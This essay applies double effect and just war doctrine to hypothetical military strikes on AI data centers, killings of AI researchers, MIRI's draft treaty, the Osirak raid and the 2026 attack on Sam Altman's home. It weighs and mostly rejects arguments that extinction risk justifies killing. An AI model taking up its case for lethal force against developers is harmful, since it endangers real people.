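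The targeted killings fail at the start, because the act the agents choose is killing these people. The deaths are also the means by which the project slows down. If the researchers moved to another city, the agents would follow them there. A defender might instead compare the researchers to enemy soldiers, whom Aquinas allows a public authority to kill intentionally. That argument doesn't rely on double effect, and it requires showing that the researchers are not innocent in Anscombe's sense.

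The coalition bombs the district to frighten the government, not to destroy the machines, so it needs the residents to suffer. Warning them to leave would make the bombing less effective, whereas warning the data center's staff would not undermine the night strike unless it gave someone time to move the chips.

The numbers are the same in each case, but the coalition's plan differs. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) shows why this difference is more than one of inner feeling. A person who intends a result works out how to bring it about, rules out plans that would get in its way, and adjusts his conduct to keep it on track. A bomber who intends to kill children has to make sure they are still there when the bombs fall, while a bomber who only foresees their deaths does not. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) makes the moral point that a person who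 aims at harm lets evil guide his action, so he must adjust what he does whenever the victim looks likely to escape.

A reader might reply that this matters little to the victims, since the 20 technicians are as dead as the 20 researchers and their families have lost as much. Defenders of double effect accept this. They hold that the principle concerns what a person may choose to do to others, not how bad the result is.

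### Real strikes and draft treaties

Governments do combine these kinds of operation. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed Iranian nuclear scientists, several of them at home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the attacks on the sites as a precedent for its Protective Actions but does not mention the scientists.

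The draft's measures for researchers are peaceful. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced systems. It argues that, with numbers this small, governments could keep in touch with a large share of the important people, interview them about their work, and offer asylum to those who report violations. The same numbers could also make targeted killings look feasible to someone planning them. MIRI also suggests that states might one day treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which courts would handle. Article XII allows the "physical disablement of specific facilities or assets", and a stricter draft would state that "assets" does not include people.

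MIRI also wants states to try economic sanctions before force, but Yudkowsky has acknowledged that sanctions can starve families. If a coalition refuses to sell a country chips, it is only withholding the dangerous item. If it blocks food so that hungry citizens will put pressure on their rulers, it uses those citizens in the same way as the district bombing does. Under double effect, the food blockade would then be impermissible, although the night strike might be permissible. The usual order of escalation, with economic pressure always before bombs, is therefore a poor guide to what is permissible here.

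### Is there a proportionate reason?

If a proportionate reason were only a favorable sum, the night strike would easily meet the last condition, because extinction is so much worse than 20 deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that the strike also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war that kills 10 million people, which adds 10,000 expected deaths. For the sum to be favorable, the strike must then lower the probability of extinction by about one in 800,000, and anyone who takes the danger seriously could believe that it does.

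Cataldo reports that Catholic moralists' handbooks generally used five standards to decide how weighty the reason had to be, rather than adding up harms and benefits: how bad the harm is, how far it depends on the act, how directly it follows, how certain it is, and how strong the person's duty is to prevent it. Four of these count heavily against the night strike. The technicians die only because of the missiles, they die at once, their deaths are nearly certain, and a state has a strong duty not to kill another country's civilians. The catastrophe would come later, and only if the developers finished the system, it proved uncontrollable, and nobody managed to stop it.

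The standards do not show that the strike is wrong, because the harm it might avert is so large, but they do make it harder to justify than it looks from the arithmetic. A serious weakness is that no handbook explains how to weigh greater certainty on one side against greater magnitude on the other, so two honest people could apply all five standards and disagree.

A better objection is that the strike might not achieve its good effect. Yudkowsky himself argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because someone else would finish the work slightly later and everyone would still die. On that view, there is almost no proportionate reason to strike one data center while others run freely, however likely one thinks catastrophe is. His proposal escapes the objection only because the strike would defend a ban that holds everywhere else. In a close parallel, Vitoria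 condemned killing innocent people to take a fortress whose capture would hardly matter.

The same reasoning applies to a strike that stops one project but makes others more reckless. If the attacked country moves its chips underground and trains with fewer precautions, the strike may increase the danger.

Aquinas's rule against needless violence also applies. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 without a bombing raid. If a worm or a severed power line would stop a training run for long enough, the coalition has no reason to accept 20 deaths. The American philosopher Michael Walzer went further in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them, even at some risk to themselves. Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday, expecting the foreign workers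 to be away, and the raid still killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. On Walzer's view, a coalition should choose the quiet shift even if the defences are stronger then, because its duty to civilians holds even when it makes the mission harder.

### The closeness problem

The three verdicts depend on identifying which harms a person intends, which is harder than it looks. In a 1967 essay on abortion and double effect, the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers trapped by rising water because a fat companion is stuck in the only exit. They have a stick of dynamite and could use it to clear the way. Foot thought nobody could take seriously the claim that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him, but it was not obvious why. The closeness problem, as it is now known, is the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely connected to the means that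 it must count as intended.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pressed this objection hardest, in *Morality and Consequences* (1981). His example is a terror bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. Bennett pointed out that the bomber strictly needs them only to seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, the plan would have worked just as well. So the bomber could claim that he intends only their apparent death, and that their real death is a side effect.

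The same argument applies to the invented strikes. The agents who kill the researchers need them only to stop working for a few years, and would be content if the researchers slept through those years and woke unharmed. The coalition that bombs the district needs the government only to believe that its citizens have died. If the argument is sound, all three operations meet the second and third conditions, and the principle no longer protects anyone.

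Some Catholic philosophers accept part of this result. Finnis, Grisez and Joseph Boyle count as intended only what a person includes in the plan he adopts. In a case that troubled nineteenth-century moralists, a doctor could save a woman in obstructed labour only by crushing the skull of the fetus. Finnis and his colleagues argued that the doctor need not intend to kill, because it is the smaller skull that helps her. Most earlier writers in the tradition had thought this plainly a killing. The view Finnis and his colleagues defend is consistent, but it makes the boundary between intended and foreseen harm depend on exactly how a plan is put together, which worried Foot.

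Anscombe thought that the immediate facts about a means limit what a person who chooses it can say he intends, so a man who places dynamite against his companion cannot say he intends merely to clear an exit. William FitzPatrick made the idea more exact in a 2006 article, arguing that a person who intends an effect that constitutes a harm also intends the harm. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes his death, whereas burning a server hall may cause the death of a technician as a separate, later event, when he breathes the smoke. His test handles the cave and the district bombing well. It is less clear when the intended effect and the death are close in time but still distinct.

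Warren Quinn's *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989) offers a version of double effect that does not depend on whether the bomber intends death. In Quinn's version, harm is hardest to justify when someone deliberately involves the victims in something so that their involvement will further his purpose. The terror bomber may not strictly need the civilians dead, but his act still falls into this category because he needs to do something to them that he foresees will kill them.

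Quinn's version restores the difference between the three strikes. The technicians' involvement does not help the night strike succeed, whereas the other two operations succeed only because of what happens to their victims. Quinn also distinguished between removing people who are an obstacle and profiting from their presence, and thought the second was worse. The agents are removing an obstacle, since they would be better off if the researchers had never existed. The coalition that bombs the district needs residents to bomb, so on Quinn's view its conduct is worse than the agents'.

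This solution does not provide an absolute rule. Quinn based the principle on the idea that people are not material for others to use without their consent, and he thought harm of this kind needs a stronger justification. He did not claim that no justification could be strong enough. Someone who accepts his version could still decide that preventing extinction justifies killing 20 researchers. The Pauline principle rules this out only because the tradition adds that intentionally killing the innocent is always wrong.

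### Does intention affect what one may do?

Some philosophers doubt that intention has any bearing on permissibility. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who is ordered to bomb a town containing both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. She observed that it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. The bombs, the deaths and the military advantage are the same either way, so the pilot should consider what the bombing would do rather than his own intentions.

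T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He held that whether an act is permissible normally depends on the reasons for and against it, while the person's own reasons bear on how well he decided. A malicious man may therefore do something permissible. Scanlon still condemned terror bombing. In his view, an exception to the ordinary ban on killing allows armies to destroy military targets when the advantage is great enough and the harm to civilians is as small as possible. Killing civilians to frighten their government destroys no military target, so the exception does not apply, whatever the bomber intends.

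Scanlon's account gives the same verdicts on the invented strikes as double effect does, at least if a data center can count as a legitimate target. A coalition could not defend the district bombing by pointing to a legitimate target, because there is none in the district. Much of double effect's practical guidance therefore still holds even if Thomson and Scanlon are right.

The two approaches differ on a strike in which a legitimate target and a tempting illegitimate one are in the same place. Suppose the 20 researchers happen to be in the data center at night. One commander bombs it to destroy the chips and regrets the researchers' deaths. Another bombs it with the same missiles in order to kill the researchers, and sees the destruction of the chips as a welcome side effect. According to Scanlon, if destroying the chips is enough to justify the strike, both commanders act permissibly,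 although the second has a murderous reason, whereas Aquinas would say that the second commits murder.

Defenders of double effect can answer that an intention is part of a plan, so it affects more than the missile launch. The second commander will postpone the attack if the researchers go home early, strike the shelter if they run there, and regard the mission as a failure if they escape the burning building. The pilot in Thomson's example is deciding what to do, not searching his mind for a motive he already has, and he may choose a plan to hit the factory but not a plan to kill the children. This answer is convincing when the two plans could lead to different conduct, but it has little force if the commanders would behave identically in every circumstance. The tradition then has to fall back on John Paul II's claim that a choice shapes the person who makes it.

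Frances Kamm, an American moral philosopher, raised a harder case. Bombing a munitions factory would normally be pointless because the enemy would rebuild it, but this raid will also kill civilians nearby, and their neighbours will be too grief-stricken to rebuild. Kamm thought the army could permissibly bomb the factory because the deaths would prevent rebuilding, as long as it did not act in order to cause them. Similarly, a coalition might find that replacing a data center's chips takes only a few months, and that a night strike is worthwhile only because the engineers it kills could not be replaced so quickly.

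Kamm's distinction between acting because of an effect and acting in order to produce it is subtle, and a commander would find it hard to maintain. Once the strike is justified only because the engineers will die, his staff have reason to prefer a night when more engineers are on duty. A coalition that wants to avoid acting in order to kill them would have to justify the strike by the loss of the chips alone.

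### Anscombe's warning about abuse

Anscombe defended double effect but distrusted many of the people who used it. In *War and Murder* (1961) she wrote that rejecting the principle had corrupted non-Catholic thought, and "its abuse the corruption of Catholic thought". She blamed the abuse on the mistaken idea that intention is a private mental act a person can perform at will. On that view, anyone could make any act lawful by directing his intention, which in practice meant making a little speech to himself about what he was really doing.

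Anscombe's main example was the bombing of cities. A devout bomber could tell himself that he was aiming at the war effort and that the deaths of the inhabitants were accidental. She knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had told him it was an accident that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were there to be killed. She replied that a person intends the means he takes to his end, whatever he tells himself, and that otherwise Paul's teaching against doing evil for a good end would have no substance.

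The warning applies to people who describe a strike on a data center as an attack on chips. That description is honest when the weapon is no more powerful than the target requires, but not when a coalition levels the surrounding streets to be sure of destroying the building, or schedules the attack for a conference that brings the leading researchers to the site. Yudkowsky's insistence on conventional missiles matters here. A nuclear weapon would also destroy the chips, but a commander who killed a city's people to destroy one building could hardly call their deaths a side effect, and would in any case violate Aquinas's rule on excessive force.

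Anscombe's remedy is to examine what people do, since they can always describe their intentions flatteringly. Planning records would show what time the coalition chose and why, which weapons it turned down, whether it gave a warning, and what it counted as success. MIRI requires a public statement identifying the assets under attack and the conditions for stopping. This would help outsiders check the coalition's intentions, although a government could write the statement in bad faith.

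### What the four conditions leave open

Cataldo calls double effect a "threshold test" and says that it was never meant to be a complete moral theory. If the night strike passes, the coalition does not murder the technicians by carrying it out. The strike is then permitted but not required, and a coalition that goes ahead still has obligations to the families afterwards.

It also does not establish that the coalition has its facts right. Under the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, anyone who trains an AI above the treaty's limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. The limit for an unmonitored cluster is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which MIRI says is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. This presumption may be useful to inspectors, but it is a much weaker ground for killing people, because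 a laboratory could break the rules out of carelessness or commercial greed. The coalition would need evidence about this particular project, and the four conditions do not specify how much.

A coalition may also have to strike more than once. MIRI expects the halt to last for decades if necessary, and a determined country could rebuild every two years. Twenty deaths might be proportionate for one strike, but a coalition that expects to strike ten times should ask before the first whether 200 deaths and the growing chance of war are proportionate.

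Above all, double effect presupposes a right to do the act that causes the harm. A surgeon needs the patient's consent before he removes her womb, and Vitoria allowed the use of cannon because he assumed the war was already just. A coalition that bombs a country over an AI system the country has not finished building cannot assume it has the right to do so.

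## Preventive force against a danger that is only estimated

A coalition that satisfies double effect still needs the right to use force. Catholic moralists judge whether it has that right by the just war doctrine, a set of conditions for going to war that goes back to Augustine and Aquinas. The Holy See's *Catechism* sets out the doctrine's present form in paragraphs 2308 and 2309. Governments have a right of self-defence once all peace efforts have failed, as long as no international authority has the competence and power to keep the peace. Even then, four conditions must hold at the same time. The damage that the aggressor inflicts must be "lasting, grave, and certain". All other means of stopping it must have proved impractical or ineffective. Armed force must have serious prospects of success, and it must not produce evils graver than the one it removes.

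Extinction would be as lasting and grave as damage can be. The word "aggressor" fits less well, because a company that trains a dangerous AI is not attacking anyone, and its government may sincerely think the system is safe. An advocate of strikes can reply that people may defend themselves against a reckless driver as well as a murderer. The advocate will find it much harder to meet the requirement that the damage be certain.

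### What "certain" can mean

The strictest reading of just war theory permits force only against an aggressor who has already begun to wage war. James Massa, the bishop who chairs the American bishops' committee on doctrine, took this view in an April 2026 statement, quoted in Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War*, that a just war "must be a defense against another who actively wages war". On this reading, no estimate of AI risk, however high, could justify a first strike. It would also rule out a first strike on an army massing at the border, though many writers on just war think a country may act before such an army crosses.

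A looser reading requires only the certainty a judge needs to convict, which rules out reasonable doubt but not every possible mistake. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is far too low to meet that standard. A statesman who shared Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95% might feel certain enough, but he would be relying on an argument that other competent people have examined and rejected, and a judge in that position would have to acquit.

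On the reading most favorable to a strike, the danger must be certain but the harm need not be. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a child and begins to squeeze the trigger. He has a one-in-six chance of killing the child, but nobody thinks a bystander has to hold back for that reason. If a 17% chance is enough to justify force when one child is at risk, a 10% chance might seem enough when everyone is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should move governments to act, since they already impose strict controls on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely.

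The revolver case shows that a probability well below 100% can justify force. But the bystander knows the odds because he can count the chambers, and the gunman would give the same figure. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are judgements about a machine that nobody has built, and experts disagree widely about them. The gunman is also knowingly endangering the child at this moment.

The comparison with nuclear power supports preventive force less than it seems to. A regulator may close a reactor that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of melting down each year. If the reactor is in a neighbouring country, the same risk might justify protests, a lawsuit or a demand for inspections, but hardly an air raid. People may refuse to accept a risk that is far too small to entitle them to kill anyone over it. MIRI mostly uses its 10% figure to argue for a negotiated halt, and it is persuasive for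 that purpose.

The figure also shrinks when a commander applies it to one building. Suppose a foreign project has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence before someone stops it or overtakes it, and a superintelligence built there would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance that this data center will cause extinction is then 2%. The expected-value formula still favors bombing it, because 2% of 8 billion people is 160 million expected deaths. But if governments struck fifty such sites, then on their own figures they should expect forty-nine of the strikes to kill people to prevent a catastrophe that would never have happened. Replacing the 10% with 95% gives 19%, slightly worse than the gunman's odds. The verdict on the strike therefore depends mainly on the probability that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which is the number experts dispute most.

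Paragraph 2309 leaves the judgement to those responsible for the common good, but it does not allow a ruler to act on whatever he happens to believe. Vitoria held that a prince's belief in his own cause is not always enough. The prince must examine the reasons for war with great care and listen to wise people who oppose it. For a strike on a data center, those opponents would include sceptics such as LeCun. A government that consulted only people already convinced of the danger would fail Vitoria's test, even if the danger turned out to be real.

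### Preemption and prevention

A state acts preemptively when it strikes an enemy who is about to attack, and preventively when the danger may only arise later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Walzer defended that attack in *Just and Unjust Wars*. He thought a state could strike first if its enemy had shown a clear intention to injure it and was actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He did not think fear of what a neighbour might do one day was enough to justify an attack.

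Lawyers draw the line in a similar place. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". After Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, Middle East Eye reported that the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguished three positions. Some lawyers allow a state to use force only after an attack has occurred, others also allow it against an imminent attack, and a few would allow it against a future threat, especially one to the state's existence. Milanovic said that most international lawyers consider the last position "legally untenable". Its best-known official defender was the George W. Bush administration, which the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog associates with the claim that a grave enough threat warrants preventive action.

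The moral objection to preventive force goes back at least to Vitoria, who asked whether Christian soldiers could kill the children of their Muslim enemies, since the boys would probably grow up to fight against Christians. He answered that they could not, because nobody may do evil even to avoid a greater evil, and because it is intolerable to kill a person for a sin he has not yet committed. His ruling concerns deliberate killing, so it applies more directly to assassinating AI researchers than to striking their machines. But his second reason also counts against preventive war in general, since the country under attack has not yet done what it is being attacked for.

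Recent Catholic statements on preventive war have been worded cautiously. In 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, remarked that the *Catechism* does not contain the concept of preventive war. Two years later the Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* said that preventive war without clear proof of an imminent attack "cannot fail to raise serious moral and juridical questions". That is a strong warning, but it does not call such a war wrong in every case.

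A strike on an unfinished AI project is almost always preventive. The exception would be a system that had already escaped control and was attacking people or about to. Bombing the data center running it would then be ordinary defence, and nobody would need an estimate of the risk of catastrophe to justify it.

### Osirak

Yudkowsky's precedent, the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, was a preventive strike based on a disputed estimate. Iraq bought the reactor from France in 1976, and both governments said it was for research. Israeli leaders believed that Saddam Hussein wanted it to make plutonium for bombs. They tried and failed to persuade France to withdraw. Israeli agents reportedly sabotaged reactor parts in a French port in 1979 and killed the head of the Iraqi nuclear programme in a Paris hotel in 1980.

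In the cabinet debate that followed, Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, wanted to keep seeking a peaceful solution because he thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon. Prime Minister Menachem Begin relied on a worst-case estimate of one to two years. He also argued that bombing the reactor once it was running could spread deadly radiation as far as Baghdad, so Israel had to strike before then or not at all. American analysts later judged that radiation danger very unlikely. The cabinet approved the raid by ten votes to six, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

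Twelve days later the UN Security Council, in *Resolution 487* (1981), condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favor. They noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, that the inspectors were satisfied, and that Israel had never joined. They called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The practical penalties were slight. The United States held back four fighter jets for about two months and blocked any punishment by the UN. Begin's government announced that the raid was a precedent for every future Israeli government.

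Whether the raid worked is disputed. Israel claimed to have set Iraq back by at least ten years, and Bill Clinton said in 2005 that the raid had been "a really good thing". Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, argues that the attack pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also provoked a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, and that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam responded by committing ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money, and only the 1991 Gulf War stopped him. The institute draws on the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who uses the term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less safe.

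If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid fails the requirement of certain damage, because Iraq had no weapons programme for Israel to stop. Begin could not have known that, but his own intelligence chief had told him he had years to spare, so the raid was not a last resort even on what he knew. Defenders can answer that Saddam later invaded Kuwait and fired missiles at Israel, and that nobody would have wanted him to have a nuclear weapon. This is a good reason to have kept watching him, but it does not show that Israel had to bomb the reactor in June 1981.

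Lawyers repeated much of this argument in 2025 over Israel's strikes on Iran, and defenders of the strikes mostly avoided claiming a right to preventive war. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* accepted that international law gives states no such right, and argued that Israel was escalating a war that Iran and its allies were already fighting. Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argued that Israel had answered an imminent attack, while Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) denied that the strikes counted as self-defence. A coalition that bombed a data center in a country it was at peace with could not use either justification, because there would be no ongoing war and no imminent attack.

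### Pope Leo XIV on just war

Just war theory became a subject of American political argument in the spring of 2026, during the American war against Iran. After Pope Leo condemned the war, Vice President J. D. Vance, a convert to Catholicism, cited the "more than 1000-year tradition of just war theory" and advised the Pope to be careful when talking about theology. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also cited the doctrine against him. Massa replied that Leo was drawing on that same tradition. *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* also defended the theory, but used it against the administration. It argued that speculative future threats do not meet the requirement of certain harm, and that an Iranian attack was hardly certain when President Trump had boasted the year before of obliterating Iran's main enrichment sites.

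A month later Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the whole Church about AI, went further than Massa had. In paragraph 192 he wrote that just war theory, which people have too often used to justify any kind of war, "is now outdated". He made an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", and said that dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness were far more effective ways to resolve conflicts. In a footnote he recalled the *Catechism*'s strict conditions and warned that people easily interpret the right of defence too broadly, which leads some to wrongly justify even "preventive" attacks, or acts of war that can hardly avoid causing graver evils than they remove.

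Vance, Johnson and Massa spoke before the letter appeared, but their remarks still bear on it. If a government may defend itself only in the strictest sense, it needs a way to tell strict self-defence from looser kinds. Leo's footnote relies on the conditions that the *Catechism* calls the traditional elements of the just war doctrine, so he has hardly abandoned the theory. The most natural reading is that he rejects it as an argument for going to war but keeps its conditions as limits on defence. He is right that politicians misuse the theory, but the primer used it to condemn a war that politicians had defended with it, so it can still restrain a government when people apply it carefully.

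Another sentence in the letter, "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation" (paragraph 198), gives critics of expected-value reasoning less support than it seems to. Leo is discussing "artificial moral agents" and the claim that machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than people, and he concludes that nobody may leave lethal decisions to machines. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the American bishops, applies the passage to autonomous weapons. Leo does not discuss a human statesman who multiplies lives by probabilities. John Paul II's argument about the object of an act is a much better authority against such a statesman.

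Leo also says nothing about the danger that would motivate a strike on a data center. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström welcomes much of the letter but faults it for never discussing extinction by a misaligned superintelligence. He calls the omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document, and notes that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Shakeel Hashim also criticized it. He attributes it to Leo's view, in paragraph 99, that AI only imitates certain functions of human intelligence, which makes it easy to suppose that AI will never seriously threaten humanity.

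The omission makes part of the footnote less useful as a guide to AI. Leo's worry that war causes graver evils than it removes depends on comparing the two, and he did not consider extinction among the evils a war might prevent. His worry that people stretch the right of self-defence does not depend on the size of the threat. If anything, it applies more strongly to AI, because a government that fears extinction can justify almost anything to itself.

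### The case for acting before it is too late

The best argument for preventive force is that force can be necessary before an attack is imminent. Imminence is usually required because, until then, something short of violence may still work. The enemy may relent, or help may come. But suppose a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him on Sunday. On Tuesday the kidnapper falls asleep, and the captive knows he will never have another chance to overpower him. Few people would tell the captive to wait, even though the killing is five days away.

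In *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, Karnavas describes a similar argument by Israel that a nuclear Iran would be a threat nobody could deter or reverse. He asks whether international law can reasonably require states to wait for a detonation. The reasoning fits AI better than it fits nuclear weapons, because a government with a bomb still has to decide to use it, and other governments can give it reasons not to. MIRI argues that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every use of the system as well as the training of new ones. It adds that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. If MIRI is right, the danger may never be visible while it is still avoidable. Requiring an imminent attack would then rule out ever using force against it.

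Defenders of the traditional rule have no easy answer to this, but they can point out that the kidnapper has already wronged his captive and announced that he will kill him. An AI developer has usually done neither. The captive's need explains why he must act on Tuesday, and the kidnapper's conduct explains why the captive may use violence against him. In the case of AI, only the need is clear. For Aquinas, need can override a claim to property but cannot justify killing an innocent person. The argument from irreversibility is therefore a better defence of sabotage that destroys chips and harms nobody than of a missile strike that kills night-shift workers.

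Other governments could use the argument too. American companies train the strongest AI systems, so a Chinese or Russian general who accepted a 10% estimate could claim the right to bomb data centers in the United States. In 1963 and 1964, officials in Washington considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb, partly because they thought a nuclear China would be intolerably dangerous. They decided against it, China tested its bomb in October 1964, and MIRI now wants China to lead the AI treaty together with the United States. Supporters of prevention can fairly reply that a bomb does not launch itself, while an AI might act on its own. They can add that nobody would be left to record a case in which waiting killed everyone, though the officials who wanted to strike China also believed they were running out of time.

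### States that never signed

MIRI's draft treaty is partly meant to avoid this choice. MIRI says that states that grasp the danger may attack AI projects with or without a treaty, and that inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would give them an alternative. But a partial halt would not last. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else might overtake them in a couple of years.

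The draft therefore applies to states that refuse to join. Article I requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to enforce the ban on outsiders, but does not oblige them to enforce it themselves. An earlier version of Article I, in *If Anyone Builds It*, also allows only members to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, and compares a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Article XII allows military action against any state, "whether a Party or a non-Party", and members promise not to retaliate or treat such action as a provocation. Under Article XV, a member can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its large clusters of chips, and other members may still attack it afterwards if it tries to build a superintelligence.

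Members can promise not to complain when another member bombs them, but they cannot make that promise for a country that stayed out. MIRI tries to cover outsiders by appealing to Article 51, and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". But Article XII permits force against a state that "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing" superintelligence. Only the research has to be imminent, while the attack on humanity may be years away or may never come. By the usual definitions this is preventive force, which most international lawyers reject. Scholars who petitioned against the 2025 strikes on Iran on Völkerrechtsblog appealed to peremptory norms, rules that states may not set aside even by treaty. If the ban on aggression is one of them, the members' agreement that a Protective Action is not aggression has no legal force against an outsider.

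The moral position of a country that never signed the treaty is less clear than its legal position. It has broken no promise, but if building a superintelligence really would endanger everyone, a country that built one would wrong everyone, just as a factory owner who poisons a river wrongs the people downstream even if he has never signed a water agreement. A widely supported treaty would also improve the evidence that the danger is real. If most governments reached that conclusion after open debate, a strike would be based on more than one cabinet's fears.

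Even so, a country can break the treaty's limits without endangering the world. The draft prohibits any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times that, and by then companies had trained roughly thirty models with more than 10^25, none of which caused a catastrophe. MIRI sets the line low on purpose, because nobody knows where the danger begins and because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year. That margin of safety is sensible for countries that accept it, but when an outsider crosses the line, that alone is weak evidence that it is about to do lasting, grave and certain damage. The draft's demand for credible evidence helps, though credible evidence can still leave a good deal of doubt.

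There is little historical support for using force against countries outside a treaty. The draft cites strikes on Iraq and Iran as precedents for military action, but both countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and nobody bombed their facilities to enforce the treaty. Israel was itself a non-member when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. North Korea withdrew from the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions.

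The Security Council offers a better legal route, because it can authorise force against a threat to the peace, and its decisions bind all UN members, including those that have not signed an AI treaty. The *Compendium* also says that only a competent international body can make such a use of force legitimate. China and the United States hold two of the council's five vetoes, so a treaty that they led would start with an advantage there. Under MIRI's draft, however, a state may still act alone if its appeal to the council fails or if it believes it has no time to appeal. Requiring the council's approval would make enforcement slower, and Russia, for example, could veto a strike even if the danger were real. But a government would have to convince others who did not share its fears. In 2003 the United States could not win the council's approval for invading Iraq, and after the invasion its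 inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons it had gone to war over.

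## Private violence and the claim that belief in extinction requires it

A government that wants to bomb a data center has to persuade its ministers and usually some allies, but a private attacker can act without persuading anyone else.

### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas that morning. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors say that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, quote court documents in which he wrote of "our impending extinction".

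The San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged the defendant with two counts of attempted murder and several other felonies (*Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) also brought federal charges, one of which carries a minimum of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The law presumes him innocent, so the motive is still an allegation.

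Two days after the attack, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. Some outlets reported this as a second attack on Altman, and Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blamed both incidents on the movement that warns of extinction. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the second incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the statement in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

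Fear of extinction is not the only source of such violence. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier that month someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers". Mowshowitz was most alarmed by ordinary Instagram users who cheered the attack on Altman for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### The charge of inconsistency

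Several critics of the AI safety movement said its warnings had encouraged the attack. Tech Policy Press argued, more mildly, that fear of the end times can lead people to do things they otherwise would not. Others thought that believing the warnings committed a person to violence. One wrote that if AI leaders are likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Some called the people who condemned the attack cowards who would not act on their beliefs, and others called the condemnations a public relations exercise.

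The argument is that anyone who believed AI will probably kill everyone, as safety advocates say it will, would use violence to stop it. Since the advocates condemn violence, on this argument they either do not believe what they say or condemn violence only because it looks bad. Mowshowitz thinks this is a trap, because advocates who accept that their belief requires violence become dangerous people whom the authorities must stop, and everyone can ignore those who reject it.

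Another version of the argument concludes that nobody should predict extinction in public, because a listener might turn violent. Yudkowsky mocks this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, since whether a superintelligence can kill everyone does not depend on what people might do if they believed it. He is right about that, although speakers can still choose their words carefully.

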